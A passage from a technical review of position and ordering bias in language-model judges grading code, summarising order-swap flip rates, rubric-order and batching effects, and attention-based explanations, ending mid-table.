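Zhao and colleagues also ran each prompt twice in the same order, at a temperature of 0.6, which makes it possible to raise the lower limit on the flip rate. Disagreement across orders exceeds disagreement between repeats by the average of (a − b)², the squared gap between the two orders. That average is at least the square of the average gap, so the flip rate must be at least the disagreement between repeats plus the square of the accuracy gap. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code generation, this minimum is 41.4% + 0.167², or about 44%.

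| Judge | Task | Disagreement between repeats | Lowest possible flip rate | Highest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Code generation | 16% | 17% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code repair | 9% | 9% | 46% |
| Qwen3-4B | Test generation | 29% | 31% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Code generation | 41% | 44% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Code repair | 34% | 38% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Test generation | 50% | 56% | almost 100% |

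The lower limits assume that repeats disagree about equally often in both orders. The missing verdicts described above affect the Qwen3-4B rows.

If the true rates are near the lower limits, most of these flips come from ordinary inconsistency. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave a different verdict on half of the test-generation pairs when given the same prompt again, the rate expected from coin tosses. Its bias towards the first slot is still real, because random variation would not favour one slot across thousands of pairs.

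Difficulty can also affect how often a judge repeats its verdict. Qwen3-4B repeated its verdict on 92% of easy and 77% of hard code-generation pairs, and on 86% of easy and 59% of hard test-generation pairs. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its verdict on between 56% and 60% of code-generation pairs at every difficulty level.

### How consistent are judges on developers' own choices?

In a competition problem one answer passes the tests and the other fails. Developers more often choose between two pieces of code that both roughly work, and *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, from March 2026, tested judges on choices of this kind. It used about 500 from each of three settings:

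- Code completion: an extension for the VS Code editor offers two ways to fill in code at the cursor, and the developer accepts one.
- Code editing: the developer highlights some code, describes a change, and picks one of two edited versions.
- Chat: the user asks a coding question and picks the better of two replies.

The two answers are often very similar. The median difference is 5 lines for completions and 9 for edits, but 123 for chat replies. Eleven language models judged each pair in both orders and had to name a winner. The prompts explicitly told them not to let the order influence their decision. (Two further judges were reward models, whose scores do not depend on order.)

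Swapping the answers was especially important for completions. The researchers kept only cases where the developer had accepted the second suggestion, because people who accept the first may not have looked at the second. The preferred answer was therefore always second in the original order, and judging each pair only in that order would have inflated the score of any judge that favoured the second answer.

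For each judge, the study reports one accuracy over all pairs and another over only the pairs with valid and consistent verdicts. It does not say how the overall accuracy treats flips, but its figures imply that they count as errors. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 55.6% overall on completions (278 of 500) and 68.14% on consistent verdicts (the same 278, out of 408). The same reconstruction matches the reported figures to two decimal places for 28 of the 33 combinations of judge and setting. Such a match would occur by chance less than one time in ten.

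Dividing the overall accuracy by the accuracy on consistent verdicts therefore gives the share of pairs with valid and consistent verdicts. For Claude Sonnet 4 on completions, that share is 408 out of 500, or 82%.

| Judge | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 76% | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83% | 77% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 72% | 81% |
| o3-mini | 81% | 69% | 78% |
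| GPT-4o | 72% | 64% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 55% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 61% | 42% |
| Skywork Critic 70B | 77% | 57% | 83% |
| Atla Selene 1 (70B) | 74% | 56% | 36% |
| Atla Selene 1 Mini (8B) | 64% | 61% | 30% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 55% | 50% | 43% |

The last four models were trained specifically for judging but were no more consistent than the best general-purpose models. The GPT-5 mini row is less certain than the others because an appendix to the study gives that model much lower overall scores, including 32.4% on chat instead of 57.6%.

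Nearly every judge was less consistent on edits than on completions. Edits also seem to be the hardest to judge. Even consistent verdicts on edits matched the developer's choice only 52–56% of the time, barely better than guessing. In a small sample of 30 examples per setting, the majority of human annotators agreed with the developer on 67% of edits and 83% of completions. If two edits are about equally good and the judge can't declare a tie, their order may decide the verdict.

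The percentages in the table are lower limits on consistency, because the study also counts outputs without a valid verdict as failures. This matters most for Atla Selene 1 Mini, whose context window holds only 2,048 tokens. It scored 29.7% overall on chats that fitted, 16.3% on chats that were cut short, and 19.0% on both combined, which implies that only about a fifth of the chats fitted. Many of its failures probably come from truncated prompts, so its 30% consistency in the table is weak evidence of a strong order effect.

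On chat, Llama 3.1 70B gave the same verdict in both orders only 42% of the time, which is lower than chance alone can explain. Either the order of the answers decided many of its verdicts or many of its outputs were invalid, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

The overall accuracies also understate how often a judge is right on a single call, because they require it to be right in both orders. A coin toss would meet that standard on only 25% of pairs, so a score of 30% is not below chance. If all of Claude Sonnet 4's inconsistent verdicts on completions were flips, a single call per pair would match the developer about 65% of the time. That is the 55.6% of pairs it judged correctly in both orders plus half of the 18.4% it judged inconsistently.

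The study's measure of position bias makes the inconsistency look smaller. It subtracts overall accuracy from accuracy on consistent verdicts, which gives 12.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 on completions, although 18.4% of pairs had no consistent verdict. In effect, this multiplies the inconsistent share by the judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs, so with the same inconsistent share, a less accurate judge appears to have less position bias.

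### General text and newer judges

Judges are not obviously more consistent on general text than on code. Feng and colleagues tested 13 models as judges on 650 questions, with six answers to each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from one capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the hard version. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie.

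| Judge | Inconsistent verdicts, easy pairs | Inconsistent verdicts, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their verdict on developers' code 12–28% of the time, which is roughly within the range for strong judges here. The human figures come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of order.

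For newer models, the main source is a comparison of 21 judges that Norman and colleagues ran in March and April 2026. It reports position bias ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. These figures measure how much a judge favours one answer position on MT-Bench, where few questions concern code. Although Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias of the 21, Feng and colleagues found, on different questions, that it was inconsistent on a quarter of their hard pairs.

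Norman and colleagues also report flip rates for 16 of the judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs with objectively correct labels. Some of the pairs concern code, but they do not report results for those separately. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Individual rates rose from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini, from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 10% to 23% for GLM-5, a model from February 2026.

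Two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead had flip rates about 40% lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from about 4% to about 2%. This is probably because JudgeBench was no longer hard for them. Both agreed with its labels about 96% of the time, and a judge that is right on 96% of pairs in each order can flip on at most 8%. MT-Bench questions are easier, but many have no single right answer, so even a strong judge can have little basis for choosing between two good replies.

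Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to make the judges comparable and to keep long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. Flip rates could be different with reasoning on, so these results may not apply to the way people normally use such models.

A later study, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), adds little evidence about newer judges. It tests position flips in eight models from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families, the newest of them MiniMax-M2.7 from March 2026, and uses general preference data rather than coding tasks. There seems to be no published order-swap test on code for any model released in the second half of 2026. The results from spring suggest that the best judges now rarely flip when one answer is clearly wrong. They provide much less evidence about two working patches that differ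 in style or design, where the judges of 2025 were least consistent.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

The studies gave judges different pairs and counted different things, so the 14 points from CodeJudgeBench, the 18% for Claude Sonnet 4 and the 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the worst judge.

How often a judge changes its verdict depends most on the choice of pairs. Shi and colleagues found that prompt length affects position bias only weakly compared with the quality gap between the answers. In tests by Feng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's inconsistency more than tripled from easy to hard pairs. That increase was larger than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B on the easy pairs, so a weak judge can appear more consistent than a strong one if it is tested on easier pairs.

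What counts as inconsistent also varies. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, with these results:

- On 10 pairs it picks the first slot both times.
- On 8 pairs it picks the second slot both times.
- On 5 pairs it names a winner in one order and a tie in the other.
- On 4 pairs it gives no usable verdict in at least one order.
- On the remaining 73 pairs its verdict stays the same.

The judge leans towards the first slot by about 2 points, which is roughly what a comparison of accuracies would show, but its flip rate is 18%. The rule used by Feng and colleagues also counts changes to and from a tie, which gives 23% before counting any unusable outputs. The study of developers' choices counts every pair without a valid and consistent winner, which would give 27% or more.

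The settings differ too. Zhao and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, Norman and colleagues used 0, and Feng and colleagues kept each model's default. Higher temperatures cause more flips that have nothing to do with order. Some prompts had the judge solve the task before comparing the answers, and others included a warning about position bias.

Even the ranking of two judges by consistency can change from one set of pairs to another. Llama 3.1 70B was slightly more consistent than GPT-4o on completions (75% against 72%) but far less consistent on chat (42% against 77%). Feng and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 a little more consistent than GPT-5, but in the study of developers' completions it was much less consistent (62% against 86%). The two studies used slightly different versions of both models, which may explain part of this reversal.

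A fair comparison needs the same pairs, prompt, settings and counting rule for every judge, and the pairs should resemble the code that the judge will grade. The test does not have to be large. With 500 pairs judged in both orders, a measured consistency of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

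## Why does the order change the verdict?

Swapping two answers changes the verdict when the effect of their order outweighs the judge's preference between them. The design of current language models explains how order affects the judge's computation, but not which position a given judge favours. Whether a swap changes the verdict also seems to depend on how close in quality the two answers seem, how they are labelled and what else the prompt says about them.

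### Close calls

A judge can have the same position bias on every pair of answers and still flip its verdict only on the close ones. Suppose that reading the code gives the judge a preference of strength d for the correct answer (negative if it prefers the wrong one), and that position bias adds a preference of strength s for whichever answer comes first. The total preference for the correct answer is d + s when that answer comes first and d − s when it comes second, and the judge is right when the total is positive. With s = 1, a pair with d = 3 gives totals of 4 and 2, so the judge is right both times. A pair with d = 0.5 gives 1.5 and −0.5, so swapping the answers changes the verdict.

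Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analysed the verdicts they had collected using stepwise regression, which adds and drops explanatory variables until the fit stops improving. Judges were more consistent when one model's answers were clearly better than the baseline's. Answer length helped to predict only which slot a judge favoured, and only slightly.

The link between consistency and the quality gap comes partly from the arithmetic, because the study calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts. Let w and l be the shares of questions that a model wins and loses in both orders. All other outcomes, including every flip, count as ties, so the gap is |w − l|/2. Since w + l can't exceed the share of consistent verdicts, the gap can't exceed 0.30 for a judge that is consistent on 60% of pairs, however much the answers differ.

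Studies that chose the pairs in advance avoid this problem. Zheng et al. and Feng et al. both found that verdicts were inconsistent far more often when one model wrote both answers than when models of different ability wrote them.

For code, whether a call is close depends on what the judge detects. The two leap-year functions differ by one short condition. If the judge detects that the condition is missing, it has a strong reason to prefer X and d is large; otherwise, d is close to zero. This would explain why Qwen3-4B showed almost no position bias on easy programs but a clear one on hard programs. The difficulty labels came from other judges' accuracy, so Qwen3-4B's own flips did not create that pattern.

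When two answers are close, a judge that can declare a tie does not always flip its verdict. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gave judges the same answer in both slots, so any verdict except a tie must come from position. A DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge declared ties on 95.8% and 99.6% of these pairs, but a Nemotron judge did so on only 42.3% and leaned strongly towards the first slot on average. When the two answers differed, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges leaned towards the second slot, a bias that the test with identical answers had not revealed.

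### How the model processes the two answers

A language model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in turn updates these vectors. In a step called attention, the layer scores how well each token matches the others, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of information from the other tokens.

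Most current models use causal attention, in which each token gives zero weight to the tokens after it. If answer X comes before answer Y, the vectors for X can contain information about the task and X but not Y, while the vectors for Y can contain information about all three. Swapping the answers reverses this. The verdict comes last and can draw on both answers, but it draws on different vectors in each order.

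The model also has to encode each token's position. The most common method, rotary position encoding, rotates the vectors used for matching by an angle that depends on position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The match tends to weaken with distance, which favours the second answer because it is closer to the verdict.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that order can affect the output only through causal attention, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and position encodings, since every other operation treats a token the same way wherever it is. They also built a version of the model in which attention runs both ways between the answers and the position numbers don't depend on the order in the prompt, and proved that swapping the answers can't change its output.

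Causal attention tends to favour early text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that this effect grows with the number of layers, and that position encodings based on distance partly offset it. A simple example with three blocks (the first answer, the second answer and the verdict) shows why depth matters. If each block gives equal weight to itself and every block before it, then after one layer the verdict's vector is one-third first answer, one-third second answer and one-third its own content. Half of the second answer's vector now comes from the first answer, so when the verdict averages the three blocks again in the next layer, its vector becomes 61% first answer, 28% second answer and 11% its own content. Real models don't use equal weights, so training can strengthen or cancel this tendency.

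Causal attention alone doesn't decide the direction of the bias, because models of similar design can favour different slots. Wang and colleagues tested the Qwen1.5 family on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. The 4-billion-parameter model was right on 29.5% of pairs when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110-billion-parameter model leaned the other way, with 87.2% and 75.7%. Judges also differ on text summaries. In the *BayesJudge* tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose the second slot both times on 794 of them and the first slot both times on one.

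Wang and colleagues also blocked attention between the answers, so that the second answer's vectors no longer contained information about the first, but they left the position encoding in place. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and programming.

| Judge | Attention between answers | Better answer first | Better answer second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
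| Llama-3-8B | Normal | 80.3% | 66.0% | +14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Blocked | 43.7% | 66.7% | −23.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Normal | 62.1% | 54.3% | +7.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Blocked | 60.7% | 44.1% | +16.6 |

Llama's result fits the theory. Without the mechanism that favours early text, the bias towards nearby text remains, so the overall bias reverses. Qwen's bias towards the first slot doubled instead. Attention between the answers affects the bias in both models, but the architecture alone isn't enough to predict the direction of the change.

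### Is it the slot or the letter?

Most pairwise prompts label the first answer "A" and the second "B". A judge that picks the first answer too often might be favouring the answer that comes first, or it might be more likely to output the letter A. Swapping the order can't separate these explanations, because whichever answer comes first is still labelled "A".

To separate the effect of position from the effect of the label, researchers can also swap the labels, so that each pair appears in both orders and with both labellings. Suppose a judge favours the first answer by 10 points when the first is labelled A and the second B, but favours the second answer by 4 points when the labels are swapped. If the two effects add up, the position effect plus the label effect is 10, and the position effect minus the label effect is −4. Coming first therefore adds 3 points, and being labelled A adds 7.

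Some evidence suggests that the answers' labels affect the verdict. Claude-v1 became much more consistent when Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in 2023, so much of its apparent preference for the first slot was a preference for the name. Models also favour certain options in multiple-choice questions, such as option A, but this could be because of the letter, its place in the list, or both.

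Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges also tend to prefer scores listed at particular positions in a grading rubric. Rearranging the list reduced the bias. Label preference is therefore unlikely to explain every position effect, although choosing a score from a list is a different task from comparing two programs.

Zhao and colleagues always labelled the first answer A in their order-swap tests on code, so we can't tell how much of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's bias towards the first slot is a bias towards the letter A.

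### Notes attached to the first slot

Zhao and colleagues tested irrelevant cues by adding short notes to the judge's prompt and leaving the code unchanged. In the tone test, the note described Assistant A as communicating "in a confident, constructive tone" and Assistant B as using "a hesitant, somewhat negative tone". The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, but the note always praised whichever came first, so the praise went to the correct answer in one order and the wrong answer in the other.

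The table shows accuracy on code generation for five versions of the prompt. The averages weight the two orders equally.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct first | Correct second | Average | Qwen3-4B, correct first | Correct second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
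| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 51.0% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |

With the tone note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right 92.56% of the time when the correct answer came first and 8.44% when it came second. It therefore picked the first answer 92.56% of the time when that answer was correct and 91.56% when it was wrong. The one-point difference is small enough to be chance, so its verdicts carried almost no information about which answer was correct. On at least 84% of pairs, it must have picked whichever answer came first, so swapping the answers changed the verdict.

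The note also made this judge look more reliable, raising its agreement with itself on repeated runs of the same prompt from 59% to 86%. A program that ignored the code and picked the first slot 92% of the time would agree with itself on about 85% of repeats (0.92² + 0.08²), so a preference for the first slot is enough to explain the judge's new stability.

Qwen3-4B had more information about which program was correct, and the notes affected its verdicts less. Its figures exclude the many inputs on which it gave no usable verdict. The note about an expert handbook happened to cancel the model's bias towards the second slot, making its accuracy equal in both orders. A study that compared only those two scores would find no position bias, even though the slot and the note were biasing the judge in opposite directions.

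The effect was also larger on difficult pairs, as the close-call explanation predicts. On easy code repairs, the "refined revision" note raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 3 points when the correct answer came first and lowered it by 2 when it came second. On hard repairs, the same note raised accuracy from 43.0% to 61.6% in one order and lowered it from 54.5% to 36.7% in the other. Anyone who tested only the first order would have concluded that the note improved the judge.

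For two pairs, Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B assigned to its verdict. On the hard pair, the judge preferred the wrong program in both orders without the tone note. With the note, it preferred whichever program came first, so swapping the programs changed the verdict. On the easy pair with the correct program second, the note lowered the probability of the correct verdict from 0.977 to 0.594, but the verdict stayed the same. Two examples can't establish a general rule, but the easy pair shows that a cue can weaken a preference without changing the recorded label.

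In practice, praise is more likely to be attached to an answer, for example in a code comment or a patch description. The judge might then choose the praised answer in both orders, and the verdict would look consistent after a swap. The swap revealed the effect here because the note stayed in one slot while the programs moved.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Reasoning should reduce flips if it helps the judge find the bug. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested this by switching Qwen3-4B's built-in reasoning on and off with the same prompts. On a sample of 1,000 RewardBench pairs, position consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3% with reasoning on. It did not change on the ordinary chat pairs, some of which nearly any judge would find easy, but it rose from 76.4% to 96.4% on the reasoning questions. Accuracy on the full benchmark's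 reasoning questions rose from 77.1% to 96.1%, which suggests that reasoning made many close calls clear.

Comparisons between different models give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were generally less affected by irrelevant cues than models without reasoning, although position bias persisted. The two groups also differ in training and ability, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

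Other evidence suggests that reasoning can make position bias worse. In their 2025 study of verdict probabilities, Wang and colleagues asked judges either to explain briefly before answering or to answer immediately. Explanations made the probabilities more extreme and produced more cases of severe position bias. A judge that leans slightly towards the first slot may write an explanation favouring the answer there, then choose that answer with near certainty. Yet explanations raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in pairwise ranking from 58.9% to 68.9%, while GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 89.7% to 88.4%.

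*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models consistently preferred later options. Inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between the options strengthened that preference. The phrase adds no information about either option, so text that merely resembles reflection can affect the verdict.

These results are compatible if the benefit of reasoning depends on whether it settles which answer is better. Qwen3-4B was highly consistent with reasoning on RewardBench, but on the harder programs in CodeJudgeBench it still favoured the second slot, despite reasoning at length in the published excerpts. In one of those excerpts, the judge first rejected a correct program because its shortcut might miss the best solution. After Zhao and colleagues added a note that this answer came with step-by-step reasoning, the judge judged the same shortcut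 correct and efficient, and picked that program. The change could be chance, since about one in six of this judge's code-generation verdicts changed on a repeat without any note. Still, it shows that the judge can produce a plausible explanation for either verdict.

### What the interventions establish

Swapping two answers changes only their order, so order is a cause of changed verdicts whenever flips exceed the ordinary variation between repeats. Zhao and colleagues also changed verdicts on code by adding notes, at least for two small judges. Their tone note praised one answer and criticised the other, so their design can't show whether the praise or the criticism changed the verdicts.

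In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a judge model's internal vectors when it scored the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a claim that most reviewers disliked it. Adding the typical difference to the vectors for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the vectors for an answer with the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. These internal differences can therefore produce biased scores, though the bias may normally arise in another way as well.

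That study scored single answers and included no coding benchmarks, so it can't show whether position bias works the same way. It also found that a negative tone lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by only 0.07 points on a ten-point scale, whereas tone was the strongest cue for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The difference may come from the model, the task or the form of the cue. Xu and colleagues rewrote the answer's prose, while Zhao and colleagues described its tone in a note.

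Changing the attention pattern shows that architecture affects position bias, and switching reasoning on shows that reasoning can reduce it for at least one small model. The evidence on model size, training and answer length is correlational because it comes from comparing existing models and answers. The evidence for the close-call explanation in code is also correlational, since hard pairs differ from easy ones in many ways besides how visible the bug is. A direct test would vary only how easy the bug in one program is to notice and measure how often the verdict flips.

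## Does grading one answer at a time avoid the problem?

In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer at a time, so the verdict can't depend on the order of two answers. But other parts of the prompt still have an order, and changing that order can change the score. Single-answer grading also has a serious drawback for code, because judges often give a correct program and a faulty one the same score.

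### The list of scores

Many scoring prompts include a rubric, which describes what each score means. For the leap-year function that omits the 400-year rule, a prompt might run:

```
Task: write is_leap(year), which returns True for leap years.
Answer: (code of Y)
Score 1: does not run
Score 2: wrong for many ordinary years
Score 3: right except for century years
Score 4: right except for a few rare years
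Score 5: right for every year
End with one score.
```

Choosing a score from this list is like answering a multiple-choice question, so an option's position can affect the choice. Counting how often the judge picks the last option isn't enough to measure this effect, because that option is usually the top score and the judge may be picking it because the answers are good.

Xu and colleagues, in their study of rubrics, solved this by showing each answer with ten versions of the list. Five count upwards from different starting scores and five count downwards, so every score appears exactly twice in every position. Suppose a judge finds 4 and 5 equally fitting for the leap-year function and always picks whichever comes later in the list:

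| Upward order | Score | Position chosen | Downward order | Score | Position chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 | 5 | last | 5 4 3 2 1 | 4 | second |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 5 | fourth | 4 3 2 1 5 | 5 | last |
| 3 4 5 1 2 | 5 | third | 3 2 1 5 4 | 4 | last |
| 4 5 1 2 3 | 5 | second | 2 1 5 4 3 | 4 | fourth |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | 4 | last | 1 5 4 3 2 | 4 | third |

This judge picks the last position four times and never picks the first. A judge that gave the same score every time would pick each position twice, whatever the score was. The average over all ten orders is 4.5, but the usual order alone gives 5 and its reverse gives 4. The upward orders alone would average 4.8, so both directions are necessary.

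Xu and colleagues tested six open models as judges on news summaries (SummEval), short stories (HANNA) and two sets of chat questions (MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench). The table shows how often each judge picked the first and last options on two of these datasets. Without position bias, every figure would be 20%.

| Judge | SummEval, first | SummEval, last | MT-Bench, first | MT-Bench, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
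| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 23.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 19.3% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 19.9% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 18.9% | 26.2% |

On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 11.4 percentage points more often than it should have, so the order of the options must have changed at least 11% of its scores. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, and the larger GPT-OSS model showed almost no position bias. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options barely changed the bias.

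Only a few questions in MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench are about coding, and the other two datasets contain none, so the size of the effect on code is unknown.

The bias remained when Xu and colleagues cut the rubric to two options, as in a yes-or-no judgment of whether code is correct. The gap between the shares of verdicts for the first and second positions averaged 17 points for both Gemma models and 5 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

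### Does the bias cancel when two answers are compared?

In pairwise grading, position bias helps one answer at the other's expense. A fixed rubric is the same for both answers, so it can't favour a model just because a script always lists that model first. If the order of the rubric's options raises every score equally, the comparison between two answers stays the same.

But reversing the list can change the verdict on a close pair. Suppose the judge in the example gives the correct leap-year function a 5 in every order. With the usual list, the faulty function also gets a 5 and the two tie. With the list reversed, the faulty function gets a 4 and the correct one wins. Similarly, a threshold such as "accept any patch that scores 5" would let the faulty function through only with the usual list.

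To see how often this matters, Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once by average score over the ten orders and once by average score over ten runs with the usual order. The two rankings had different top answers on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. For MT-Bench, the range was 15% to 29%.

These figures probably overstate the effect of position bias. At temperature 0, ten runs in the same order give nearly the same whole number each time, so several answers can tie for the top score. Averaging over different orders can break these ties even if the judge favours no position. This would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Whether the cause is bias or ties, though, the answer picked depended on the rubric's order.

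### The list of criteria

When a prompt asks for several scores at once, such as correctness, readability and efficiency, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria for the stories and summaries as they had the score options, and position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries.

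A shift of this kind can distort a total score if some criteria have more weight than others. It can also mean that a finding like "this model's code is more correct than it is readable" partly reflects which criterion came first.

Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt removes the order of the criteria but requires more calls. It may also improve accuracy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judging true-or-false criteria together rather than separately lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Joint judging also made Qwen2.5-3B, a small judge, answer "true" more often at every position in the rubric, especially the early and middle ones.

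### Names of scores and reference answers

Changing how a rubric names its scores can also change a grade. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested five judges with a standard five-point prompt, then changed one part of it at a time. The table shows the share of scores that changed for three of the judges on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers to varied instructions.

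| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List scores from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 28.6% | 46.2% |
| List scores in random order | 22.6% | 26.1% | 34.9% |
| Use the letters E to A | 18.2% | 25.1% | 30.5% |
| Use Roman numerals | 16.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Add a reference answer marked 5 | 45.5% | 37.6% | 36.5% |

Most changes were small. When GPT-4o's score changed after the list was reversed, it moved by about 1.2 points on average. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because the study relied on a temperature of 0 to keep scores stable, and hosted models' scores can vary even then.

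A changed score isn't necessarily worse. GPT-4o's scores agreed slightly better with human scores when the list ran from 5 down to 1. The reference answer changed the most scores for GPT-4o, but it also gives the judge useful information, and a reference marked 5 produced the best agreement with humans. References marked 1 to 4 were riskier because several judges tended to give the new answer a score close to the reference's.

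### Several answers in one prompt

A script can save money by putting many answers in one prompt and requesting a separate score for each. The judge then scores each answer with all the others in its context, along with any scores it has already generated, even though the output looks like single-answer grading.

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how often verdicts change when items are graded alongside different items. They had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade 2,000 items for each of three tasks in batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches and had the models grade them again. In two of the tasks, rating harm in online comments and marking students' short answers, the new batches changed 11–22% of decisions. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, changed at most 8%. Four larger models changed 6–15% of their decisions. In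 the third task, giving reviews star ratings, only 3–4% of decisions changed, probably because those reviews are easy to rate.

In one example, Qwen3-4B marked a student's answer correct when grading it alone. When the same answer was graded in three different batches, the model marked it partly correct in two and correct in the third. Most of the variation between batches came from the answer's position and the order of the other answers. Which other answers were in the batch had a smaller effect.

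Xie and Alanwar also edited the text the judge had generated so far to find out how the other items affect a verdict. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the other items' texts changed 9–26%. So the judge's earlier verdicts affect its later ones, even if the texts stay the same.

These changes barely affected overall accuracy. The study measured how well the scores separated positive from negative cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Batching changed this measure by between −0.033 and +0.010. New errors on some items offset corrected errors on others, much as flips in opposite directions cancel when two accuracies are compared.

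Small shifts in scores can also change many decisions. Suppose the judge's underlying scores follow a bell curve and it accepts the top half of items. Xie and Alanwar show that if the batch accounts for a small share D of the variance in these scores, two random batches will disagree on about √(2D)/π of the items. That is 4.5% of decisions when D is 1% and about 14% when D is 10%. Because disagreement grows with the square root of D, making D ten times smaller still leaves about a third of the changed decisions.

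These items were unrelated, whereas several programs for one task are competing answers. Search engines are a closer comparison because they score many passages against the same query. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), the judges Claude Sonnet and Nova Pro scored passages far lower in a joint prompt than one at a time, except at the very front of the list, while GPT-4o's scores changed little. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) found that reordering the candidates for a query can change decisions without changing the overall quality of the ranking.

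None of these experiments used code. But if a judge behaves as Sonnet or Nova Pro did, a script that always puts the same model's program first would give that model an advantage, just as in pairwise grading. The only way to rule this out is to grade each program in a separate prompt.

### Tied scores on code

A judge that grades each program in a separate prompt may still fail to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Jiang and colleagues had ten judges separately score each program in CodeJudgeBench's code-generation pairs from 1 to 5, then compared the two scores in each pair. Only one program in each pair is correct, but between 37% and 60% of the comparisons ended in a tie. The table shows three of the judges.

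| Judge | Correct program scored higher | Faulty program scored higher | Tie | Accuracy, ties counted as half | Accuracy in pairwise grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 7% | 47% | 69% | 77% |
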